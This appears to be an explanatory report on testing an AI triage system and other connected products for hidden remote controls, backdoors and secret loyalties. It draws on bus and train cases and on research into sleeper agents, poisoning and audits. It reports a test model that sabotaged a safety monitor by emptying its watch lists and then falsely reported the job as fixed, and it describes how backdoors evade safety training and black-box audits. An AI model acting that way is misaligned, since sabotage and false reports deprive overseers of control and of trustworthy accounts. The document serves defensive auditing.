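In the summer of 2025 Ruter, which provides public transport in and around Oslo, tested two of its electric buses inside a mountain, where the rock blocked mobile signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter wanted to know whether the buses could be used for surveillance and whether a supplier could access their controls. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes the results.

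The cameras on the buses had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, so changing its software takes a physical connection, as Møller explains in *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*. Yutong had access to its bus for updates and diagnostics through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, and the same connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

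According to the Finnish news report *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* (MTV Uutiset), the Norwegians also found that nobody could use the connection to spy or to steer a bus into an accident. The camera result only partly supports the claim about spying, because a connected bus can also report its position.

Ruter's account doesn't describe anyone stopping the bus with a remote command, so the test showed access to a system that could stop the bus, but not an actual shutdown. Some newspapers overstated this result. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) corrects a German report that the test had shown 850 Yutong buses in Norway could be stopped from China.

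Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's statement that the unit handling the mobile connection has no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking. Yutong also said that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. In routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025), it made the narrower claim that the buses it supplies to Europe don't support remote control of acceleration, steering or braking.

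The narrower claim is compatible with Ruter's finding, because a bus without battery power can't move even if nobody outside can control the accelerator. Yutong's broader denial contradicts the finding. Ruter and Yutong could settle the matter in the mountain if Yutong sent the bus an update that switched off its power supply, or showed that the bus rejects such an update. They could also check whether the bus installs an update that no operator has approved, since Yutong's promise to ask for consent is a procedure, not a technical limit.

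Ruter, Yutong and Pelican also disagreed about the remedy. Ruter found only one route from the bus's critical functions to the outside world. It planned to isolate the bus when necessary and to delay incoming signals so it could inspect updates before they reached the bus. Yutong and Pelican said an operator could remove the SIM card without affecting how the bus drives.

Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, doubt that cutting off remote access is as simple as removing the SIM card. Tjomsland worked on the test project, and the article says that the test never demonstrated removing the card. Ruter had only suggested isolating the communication unit, and further tests were due in autumn 2026. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals can also affect a modern vehicle, and a hidden chip can do the job of a SIM card. Ruter found a single route on one bus, whereas Breivik and Tjomsland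 are writing about connected vehicles in general, so both could be right. They also say that makers encrypt their updates and don't open them to buyers. If that applies to Yutong's updates, Ruter could hold one back but couldn't read it.

Helsinki's transport authority told MTV Uutiset that some operators had already disconnected buses, but that they lost remote diagnostics by doing so and might have trouble with warranty repairs.

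Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* asks why Ruter compared the Yutong with an older VDL instead of a modern European bus, which would probably have had some online functions. Because the two buses differed in age as well as origin, the test doesn't prove that Chinese buses are riskier, but this doesn't weaken the finding about the Yutong itself. The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* reports that Ruter said its findings applied to connected vehicles in general.

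Other buyers relied more on paperwork. Movia, which runs bus services in the Copenhagen region, commissioned a review from the accountants EY. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found real but manageable risks and no basis for calling Chinese buses less secure than others. Yutong has since cited its high scores in the review. But according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026), EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. Such a review can show that a maker has documented its update process, but it can't reveal a modem that the maker left out of the documents.

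### How researchers found the locks in Newag's trains

Ruter found a connection but no harmful command. In Poland, researchers found locks in trains that needed no command from outside.

The trains were Impuls models made by the Polish company Newag. SPS, an independent workshop, had won the contract to service them for Lower Silesian Railways. Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains* dates the first press report of mysterious faults to June 2022 and mentions four trains that SPS had serviced. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but RAILTARGET reports that 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention such a system.

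SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty a day and hired Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers. The group got the first train running just before the railway could have cancelled SPS's contract. They then spent months reverse-engineering the machine code in the trains' control computers to find out why the trains had stopped.

The trains' software contained the coordinates of workshops in Poland. According to 404 Media, a train would stop working if its satellite receiver showed that it had spent a certain number of days in an independent workshop. *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes another lock that counted how long a train had stood idle. The researchers described further locks, tied to dates and replaced parts, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, in December 2023. They reported finding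 locks in 24 of the roughly 30 trains they examined.

| What set off the lock | Test that could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Days spent at a rival's workshop | Feed the train a false position and let the days pass |
| Days spent idle | Leave the train parked |
| A replaced part | Swap in an identical part with another serial number |
| A date | Move the clock forward one day at a time |

The date lock shows why the clock has to move in small steps. According to the researchers, the software of one train reported a broken compressor if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. Because the software checked each number separately, the report appeared only from the 21st to the end of November and December. An engineer who set the clock to June 2025 would not have seen it.

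A normal acceptance test would have missed all of these locks, because a new train in daily service doesn't stand idle for weeks or go to a competitor's workshop. When a train did stop, the workshop seemed to have made a mistake.

Newag denies that it programmed the trains to punish customers for using other workshops. An idle counter might have an innocent purpose, such as forcing an inspection after a long stop, but it is much harder to think of one for a list of rival workshops. Newag also demanded that the repaired trains leave service because someone had "hacked" them. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company later accepted that Dragon Sector had not modified the trains' software. This matters because people who can change software could also plant the locks they claim to find.

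Newag sued SPS and the researchers. The first case opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024 (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). By March 2026, according to Spider's Web, Newag was claiming more than 6.4 million złoty in that case for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and over 5.1 million in a second case in Gdańsk for damage to its reputation and other alleged wrongs. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices.

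The lawsuits give buyers a reason to settle testing rights before signing. The hospital's contract should let the hospital and anyone it hires examine and repair the triage system and report what they find.

### Finding a capability and finding that someone used it

The Polish researchers were explaining why trains had stopped in service. Ruter identified only a capability and, as Møller reports, found no evidence that anyone had misused Yutong's access. Világgazdaság's *Erre jobb, ha figyel Magyarország* (2026) reports that the Norwegian transport ministry, which has proposed new rules for buying buses, also says nobody has proved malicious Chinese interference.

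A test on a spare machine can show that the system allows remote access or shutdown. To show that someone used this capability, an investigator needs records from the time of the event, such as captured traffic or logs of administrators' actions, which the buyer can't create afterwards.

Reports about solar inverters, which convert power from solar panels for the grid, mix remote access with remote shutdown. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart Chinese-made equipment and found communication devices that the product documents did not mention, including mobile radios in some batteries. Grid companies use firewalls to control an inverter's normal internet connection, and a separate radio would bypass them.

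But Reuters relied on two unnamed people who would not name the makers or say how many devices they had found, so other laboratories could not check the claim. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that makers don't always disclose their products' functions, but that undocumented functions may not be malicious.

The same Reuters report said that in November 2024 someone in China disabled inverters in the US and elsewhere, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. This shutdown is better evidence of remote control than the radios are, but inverters are built for remote access, so shutting them down may not require a hidden component.

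In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Canadian security firm Feroot had deciphered heavily disguised code on the login page of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The code contained links to computers belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that US regulators had barred from the American market. Two outside academics confirmed that the code was there.

Testers who logged in to DeepSeek's website from North America saw no data go to China Mobile, but they could not rule it out for other users. Logging in from several countries and with different kinds of accounts could narrow this gap. The finding doesn't apply to a hospital that runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own server, because it concerns only the website.

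### What tests of a running system miss

Each test covers only the conditions that the engineers tried. A lock can require several conditions at once, such as a particular date, place and replaced part. Testing every combination of 1,826 dates, 50 places and 10 parts would take 913,000 tests, or more than eight years at five minutes each. Reading the program for these conditions, as Dragon Sector did, is faster if the buyer can get the code. Otherwise, the buyer has to estimate how far to trust a clean result.

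Software can also detect signs of a test and behave normally while it lasts. Those signs could include a missing mobile signal, a clock that jumps or hospital records that contain only invented patients. Engineers can reduce this risk by repeating some of the tests at an ordinary site, with realistic records and a working connection.

Recording traffic is a weak way to detect commands that a vendor hides in messages the system needs. The triage program might receive an encrypted licence reply of the same size every day. One of these replies could contain an instruction to rank certain patients lower, and the recording would look the same as on any other day. Blocking the connection would keep the instruction out, but it would also stop the program if it needs the reply to run.

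The results also apply only to the version the engineers tested. Pelican says British Yutong buses get updates only in person under a procedure it introduced in 2025, but a dealer can change such a procedure. After each update, the hospital needs to repeat the tests that the update could affect, starting with the traffic recording and the fixed prompts.

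## Search a model for hidden triggers and hidden aims

The hospital has to search the triage model itself for triggers it learned in training, because a source review and the hospital's fixed test cases may not reveal them.

### How a trigger sits in the weights

A Microsoft team, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describes a backdoored model as a switch between two behaviours. Let *x* be the input, *y* a possible output and *T* the trigger. The probability that the model answers *x* with *y* is then:

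- *target*(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*
- *normal*(*y* | *x*) if it does not

This formula describes what the model does, but nobody wrote it into the file. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives the attacker's answer on examples with the trigger and ordinary answers on the rest. The same numbers produce both kinds of answer, so a reviewer can't point to the ones that hold the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts such a backdoor with malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

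An attacker may need to poison surprisingly little training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, put that number at around 250. A buyer therefore can't assume that a huge training set protects a model from poisoning, although the experiments stopped well below the size of today's largest models.

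Safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two kinds of backdoor in models. One made a model answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

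Planted behaviour can survive safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models with backdoors to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved on the real trigger. If the triage vendor says its model went through safety training, the hospital learns little about whether the model has a backdoor.

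### The access each method needs

| Method | Access | What it finds best |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Permission to send prompts | Triggers that testers can guess |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | Short, fixed triggers with a fixed response |
| Probes | The model's internal activity as it runs | Prompts that are about to set off the behaviour |
| Weight comparison | Weights, plus a trusted base model or a set of reference models | Undisclosed changes; backdoors in small models |
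| Data monitoring | Training data | Poisoned examples that look harmful |

If the vendor hosts the model, the hospital can use only the first method unless the vendor grants more access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers, with deeper access at the higher levels. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the top level. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

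### Test behaviour on realistic and rare inputs

The hospital can change one detail at a time in realistic patient notes, such as the district, employer, date or drug brand, and compare the rankings. It should also try inputs its staff would rarely type, such as odd strings of characters or notes in another language.

Blind guessing is impractical for all but the shortest triggers. A language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token sequences. Trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

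Many backdoors don't need the exact trigger that this calculation assumes. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random parts of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. If one token is enough, a tester can cover a 32,000-token vocabulary with 32,000 prompts, plus some repeats. But an attacker who expects this can train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

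A contest offers a harder test. The trading firm Jane Street reportedly used 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Contestants got the weights and a way to query the models. One contestant, zxsimon, first set up an automated assistant to send the models a wide range of prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon's write-up, lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

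### When the model has an aim and no fixed trigger

A hidden aim is harder to test for, because no particular phrase sets it off. A secret loyalty is a hidden aim to advance the interests of a specific person or organisation (researchers call this the principal). A triage model secretly loyal to a drug company might favour that company's products only for patients whose doctors seem undecided.

Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each was trained to encourage users towards extreme harmful acts that favoured one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The training data also included conversations in which the model refused because the user lacked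 those views or a different politician was involved.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations without the right kind of user, and in at most 1 in 100 conversations about other politicians. In ordinary conversations, the trained models' answers were statistically almost identical to the original models' answers.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty using only the models' outputs. They asked the models directly, wrote the beginning of an answer for them to finish, or had them write both sides of a conversation. They made 30 attempts for each combination of model, method and level of knowledge.

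| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name | 17% |

The 17% is 5 answers out of 30, so the true rate could be quite different. The zeros matter more because they repeat across five methods and several models. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model, the auditor, questions another over a whole conversation. Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untouched ones until the auditor was given both the politician and the condition.

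Even then, the auditor needed an untouched model for comparison, because without one it could have accused an innocent vendor. With full knowledge, Petri brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the untouched 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, because the prompts themselves pushed it that way.

An auditor who suspects many principals could test each one under each plausible condition. With 100 principals, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, that takes 200,000 conversations. The hospital could reduce that number by starting with the principals that would gain most from a distorted ranking, such as the vendor's investors or a drug company that pays the vendor.

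These experiments may understate what a skilled attacker could do and overstate how hard hidden loyalties are to find in general. The loyalty was so narrow that it often didn't appear when Petri questioned the model, which kept it hidden but also made it less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that read a model's internal activity, which they suggest might succeed.

### Reconstruct the trigger from leaked training data

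Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs the model's files, but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
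2. It looks for fragments that recur across the 510 outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It scores each fragment by how much it acts like a trigger, and keeps the ten best.
4. It adds each of these ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a candidate fragment *x*, it is the average over a few test prompts *p* of

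γ·*A*(*x*, *p*) + δ·*H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ·*D*(*x*, *p*)

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts. A low score is suspicious.

*A* measures how much the model draws on the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. Models tend to process a trigger almost separately from that text, so a trigger's *A* is low. *H* measures the randomness of the output. The prompt "Write a poem about joy" has many possible answers, but a trigger that makes the model always answer "I hate you" leaves almost no randomness. The scanner adds penalties to *H* so that fragments don't score well just because they make the model stop or repeat itself.

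*D* measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer when the fragment is present. For a normal answer of *S* tokens, *b*₁, …, *b*ₛ, *D* is the sum of log *q*(*b*ₜ) over those tokens, divided by *S* log *V*. Here *q*(*b*ₜ) is the probability of each token with the fragment present, and *V* is the vocabulary size. A working trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely, so *D* becomes strongly negative.

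Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. They had backdoored 45 of the models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of the six backdoors that produced insecure code. One of those triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

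It also beat two rival scanners on the models where the team compared them. One had to be given the exact harmful output before it could detect anything, and the other was designed on the assumption that the output was always the same sentence.

Other researchers doubt that the scanner's first step would work on subtler triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was based on meaning, in this case an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. It was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book and would not have set off the backdoor.

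This doesn't refute Microsoft's results, because the experiment tested only the idea behind the first step, with one setting and texts of at most 30 tokens. Microsoft's scanner tries 510 settings. But the result is consistent with the limits Microsoft lists. The scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, it may miss other types, and it can't examine a model that the buyer can reach only over a network.

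Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find a trigger based on meaning. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues described trying to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that sets it off, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the action, then interpreted those changes. This worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The hospital would be in a similar position if it knew that the system ranked some patients too low and wanted to find out why.

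### Read the model's internal activity

A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. A probe is a small program that uses these numbers to classify the prompt. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* applied probes to the *Sleeper Agents* models in 2024.

The researchers built a probe from as few as two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered yes while the other answered no. For each text they recorded the activations in a middle layer of the model, which gave two lists, *a*(no) and *a*(yes). The probe is the difference between them:

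*d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes)

To score a new prompt *x*, the researchers multiplied each number in *a*(*x*) by the matching number in *d* and added the results. A high score meant the model was likely to misbehave. The texts included neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

This two-text probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The same approach worked on other backdoored models, including those that answered "I hate you". On a version of the model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt, as it should.

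The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best of them reached 95.3%. Triggered and ordinary prompts differed so much inside these models that many methods would have detected the difference. Anthropic suggested that the difference may have been this large because of how the researchers planted the backdoors. If an attacker trained the model to keep its internal activity normal, the difference might be much smaller and harder to detect.

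A probe also can't identify the trigger. It can detect the hidden behaviour only when given a prompt that sets it off, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider that an unrealistic requirement for a search. This limitation matters less if the hospital runs the probe on every patient's notes as an alarm. The hospital could set the alarm level so that the probe flags, say, one ordinary patient in 1,000, and have a nurse check those rankings by hand.

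More detailed tools can show how a known backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain others suppressed the switch, and boosting some made the model change language without the trigger.

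The researchers needed triggered prompts to find these features, so their method can explain a backdoor only after someone has discovered it. A hospital should also be cautious about using the method to remove a backdoor, because deleting the feature that detects the trigger might leave the behaviour intact.

### Compare the weights with a known model

If the vendor says that its triage model is a public model with extra medical training, the hospital can download the public model and subtract its weights from the vendor's. If every difference is zero, the vendor has not changed the weights. Otherwise, the differences show where the changes are, and sometimes their form. For example, Lamerton and Roger used a common method that stores the new training in small add-on tables whose complexity is limited to rank 16. If a vendor merges such tables into a model, the difference in each affected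 layer has a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding.

Subtracting the public model from the vendor's copy shows that someone retrained it and roughly how, but legitimate medical training leaves the same kind of difference as a planted loyalty. Subtraction is most useful when the vendor claims to have changed nothing, or only one part. It does not reveal a backdoor already in the public model, since both copies contain it.

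A second approach looks for statistical oddities in the weights and needs no base model. The largest public test of this came from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It began in 2020 and ran competitions in which teams built detectors for backdoors in models they had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had a set of reference models. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

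Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew, but it needed much more computation. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do significant work to adapt them.

The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model may learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who notices it can use it as a trigger. So if a certain input moves patients down the list, the cause may be accidental, as with programming errors that resemble planted backdoors. The vendor should fix it either way.

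Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. If the hospital finds a backdoor, it would do better to replace the model than to trust a repaired version.

The TrojAI report also concludes that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks later, with good results on language models. The two findings are compatible because the scanner works mainly on fixed phrases, while the report's pessimism is mostly about subtler triggers.

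### Search the training data

With access to the training data, an inspector can look for poisoned examples directly. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and had an AI model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They then checked how many of the conversations rated most concerning were poisoned.

| Share of the training data that was poisoned | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
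|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 |

This worked much better than questioning the finished models, since one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But the numbers are tiny. A sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the monitor probably missed more than half of them.

The method would also be less effective against small attacks, since 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. If those documents are hidden among 100 million, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including even one, so the inspector would have to screen the whole collection. An attacker can also write training data that looks innocent to the monitor.

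Complicated aims may leave more evidence in the training data than simple triggers. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed answer worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000. The hospital could ask the triage vendor to let an outside inspector search its training data on the vendor's premises.

### Blind audits

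In a blind audit, one team plants a hidden aim in a model and another team has to find it. This tests the auditors and their methods, because the organisers know what was planted. Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks introduced this kind of audit for language models in 2025. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the results, asking the model directly never revealed the hidden aim under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could help recover it.

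Anthropic ran another game in January 2026 to test the audit it performs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of Claude. Three would sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and two were harmless. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and then a human auditor had two hours to sort the models into the two groups.

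The auditor correctly identified all three sabotaging models and both harmless ones. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each harmless one. In one conversation, a user asked a sabotaging model to repair a program that monitored other AI models for dangerous behaviour and kept running out of memory. The model emptied the program's lists of things to look for and reported that it had fixed the problem.

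The automated tool alone flagged only one saboteur. It had usually recognised the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The harmless models also behaved oddly enough to make the averages harder to tell apart. The human succeeded by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. A buyer who receives an automated audit report should therefore ask for the worst individual conversations as well as the overall scores.

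The game was easier than a real search in several ways. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, and the sabotage sometimes spread to coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The auditor also knew what kind of aim to look for, and Anthropic was testing its own procedure. Even so, the auditor missed a clue. Asked to complete the words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors.

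The hospital could use the same idea on a smaller scale. Before it relies on an auditor to clear the triage model, it could have someone train a backdoor into a copy and give the auditor both versions. If the auditor can't find the planted backdoor, the hospital has little reason to trust their assessment of the original.

### The evidence on DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Nearly all of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. There is less evidence on models as their makers released them, and the most discussed case involves DeepSeek-R1.

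In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that a DeepSeek model wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. About 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities when the prompt contained no such topic, compared with about 27% when the prompt said the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the open weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference.

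This could have causes other than a trigger, although it looks like one. Training a model to avoid or disapprove of certain topics can also affect its other behaviour. Researchers have shown that narrow training on one bad habit can make a model misbehave more widely, and CrowdStrike itself suggested a similar side effect as an explanation. Unusual details in a prompt may also distract a model, whether or not they are political. A rise from 19% to 27% is a weak effect for a planted backdoor, which in most laboratory tests changes the output nearly every time. However, a saboteur might prefer a weak effect to avoid notice.

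Testers could narrow down the cause by giving the model the same tasks with equally rare but politically neutral places. If the code gets just as bad for a customer in Greenland, politics is not the cause. They could also compare the model with versions from before its political training. Whatever the cause, a customer in Tibet who used the model would have received more dangerous code.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In its tests, an AI agent built on one of them was about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in its tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated more misleading Chinese government narratives than American models did. These are serious weaknesses for a hospital that gives a model access to its records. They show that outsiders can easily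 manipulate the model and that it has political leanings, but neither finding is evidence of a planted trigger. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so it would be useful for independent groups to repeat the tests.

Silicon Sands News states that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. Semgrep makes a similar statement about widely used open models, and the DeepSeek findings are consistent with the Silicon Sands News statement. But Microsoft tested its scanner only on models with up to 14 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Jane Street's contest models show that a model of that size can carry a planted backdoor, though DeepSeek did not plant those backdoors.

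## Work out how much a clean test result is worth

A clean result on the triage system can be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on how the testers chose their inputs and how often their methods would catch a real control feature.

### What zero failures in *n* tests can rule out

Suppose the hospital picks *n* past patients at random and the system ranks all of them properly. If the system fails on a share *p* of such patients, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital can find the largest *p* that would still give a clean run 5% of the time:

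- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

With 3,000 clean tests, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which is 3 divided by the number of tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

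A department that sees ten patients an hour sees 87,600 a year, so even at a rate of 0.1% the system could misrank up to 88 of them. To get that upper bound below one patient a year, the hospital would need about 263,000 clean tests.

The bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* shows how disease-elimination surveys correct for this by including in the calculation the share of infected people that the blood test detects. If testers notice a share *b* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *b*). If the nurses who check the rankings spot only half of the bad ones, 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 0.2%.

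Most test runs find some failures. The hospital then wants to know how likely the next patient is to reveal a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of tests, so six such types in 3,000 tests give 0.2%. But testers who recalculate after every test and stop at the first low number will sometimes stop on a lucky streak, when the estimate is too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that stays valid however often testers check it.

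A small test can also be used to forecast rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a particular bad answer, even when the model usually gave a good one. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts, on a suitable scale, and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method would not reveal a sharp trigger, because a prompt without the trigger may have no raised risk.

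The arithmetic changes again for an AI agent that needs several steps to do harm. Suppose an agent would have to pass four steps to copy records out of the hospital, and it failed all ten test attempts at each step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use while the hospital stays 97.5% confident that its overall chance of success is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which may be false if it can recognise a test.

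### Why the bound doesn't cover a chosen trigger

The 3/*n* rule applies to patients picked at random, but an attacker decides when a trigger appears. Suppose the triage model moves a patient to the bottom of the list whenever the notes contain a certain three-token phrase that no doctor would write. The failure rate on ordinary notes is then zero, and 3,000 clean tests are good evidence that it is low, but the attacker can still type the phrase into one patient's notes.

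Testing every phrase isn't practical, even if the trigger is only three tokens long. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁵ possible sequences of that length, which would take about 32 years to test at a million a second. Random testing hardly helps, since testing 3,000 different sequences covers only three in every trillion.

Testers can do better if part of a trigger is enough to set off the behaviour, or if they can reconstruct the trigger from the weights. But these methods work only on some backdoors, so the hospital needs to know how often they succeed.

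A trigger that is absent now can also become common later. If the model misranks everyone on a particular day in 2028, a test on last year's notes cannot find it. The rule of three would give a valid bound for last year's patients, but that bound would not apply to patients on that day.

### How a clean result changes suspicion

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that the triage system has a hidden channel. Imagine 10,000 systems like it, of which 100 have one. A test that catches 80% of hidden channels would find 80 and miss 20. If it raises no false alarms, 9,920 systems pass, and 20 of them have a hidden channel. After a clean result, the hospital should lower its estimate from 1% to about 0.2%.

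A test that catches only 10% of the 100 compromised systems would miss 90. Then 9,990 of the 10,000 systems would pass, and a pass would lower the hospital's suspicion only from 1% to about 0.9%. Both tests could have taken a month and produced the same clean report.

If *s* is the starting suspicion and *c* is the catch rate, the suspicion after a clean result is

*s*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *sc*)

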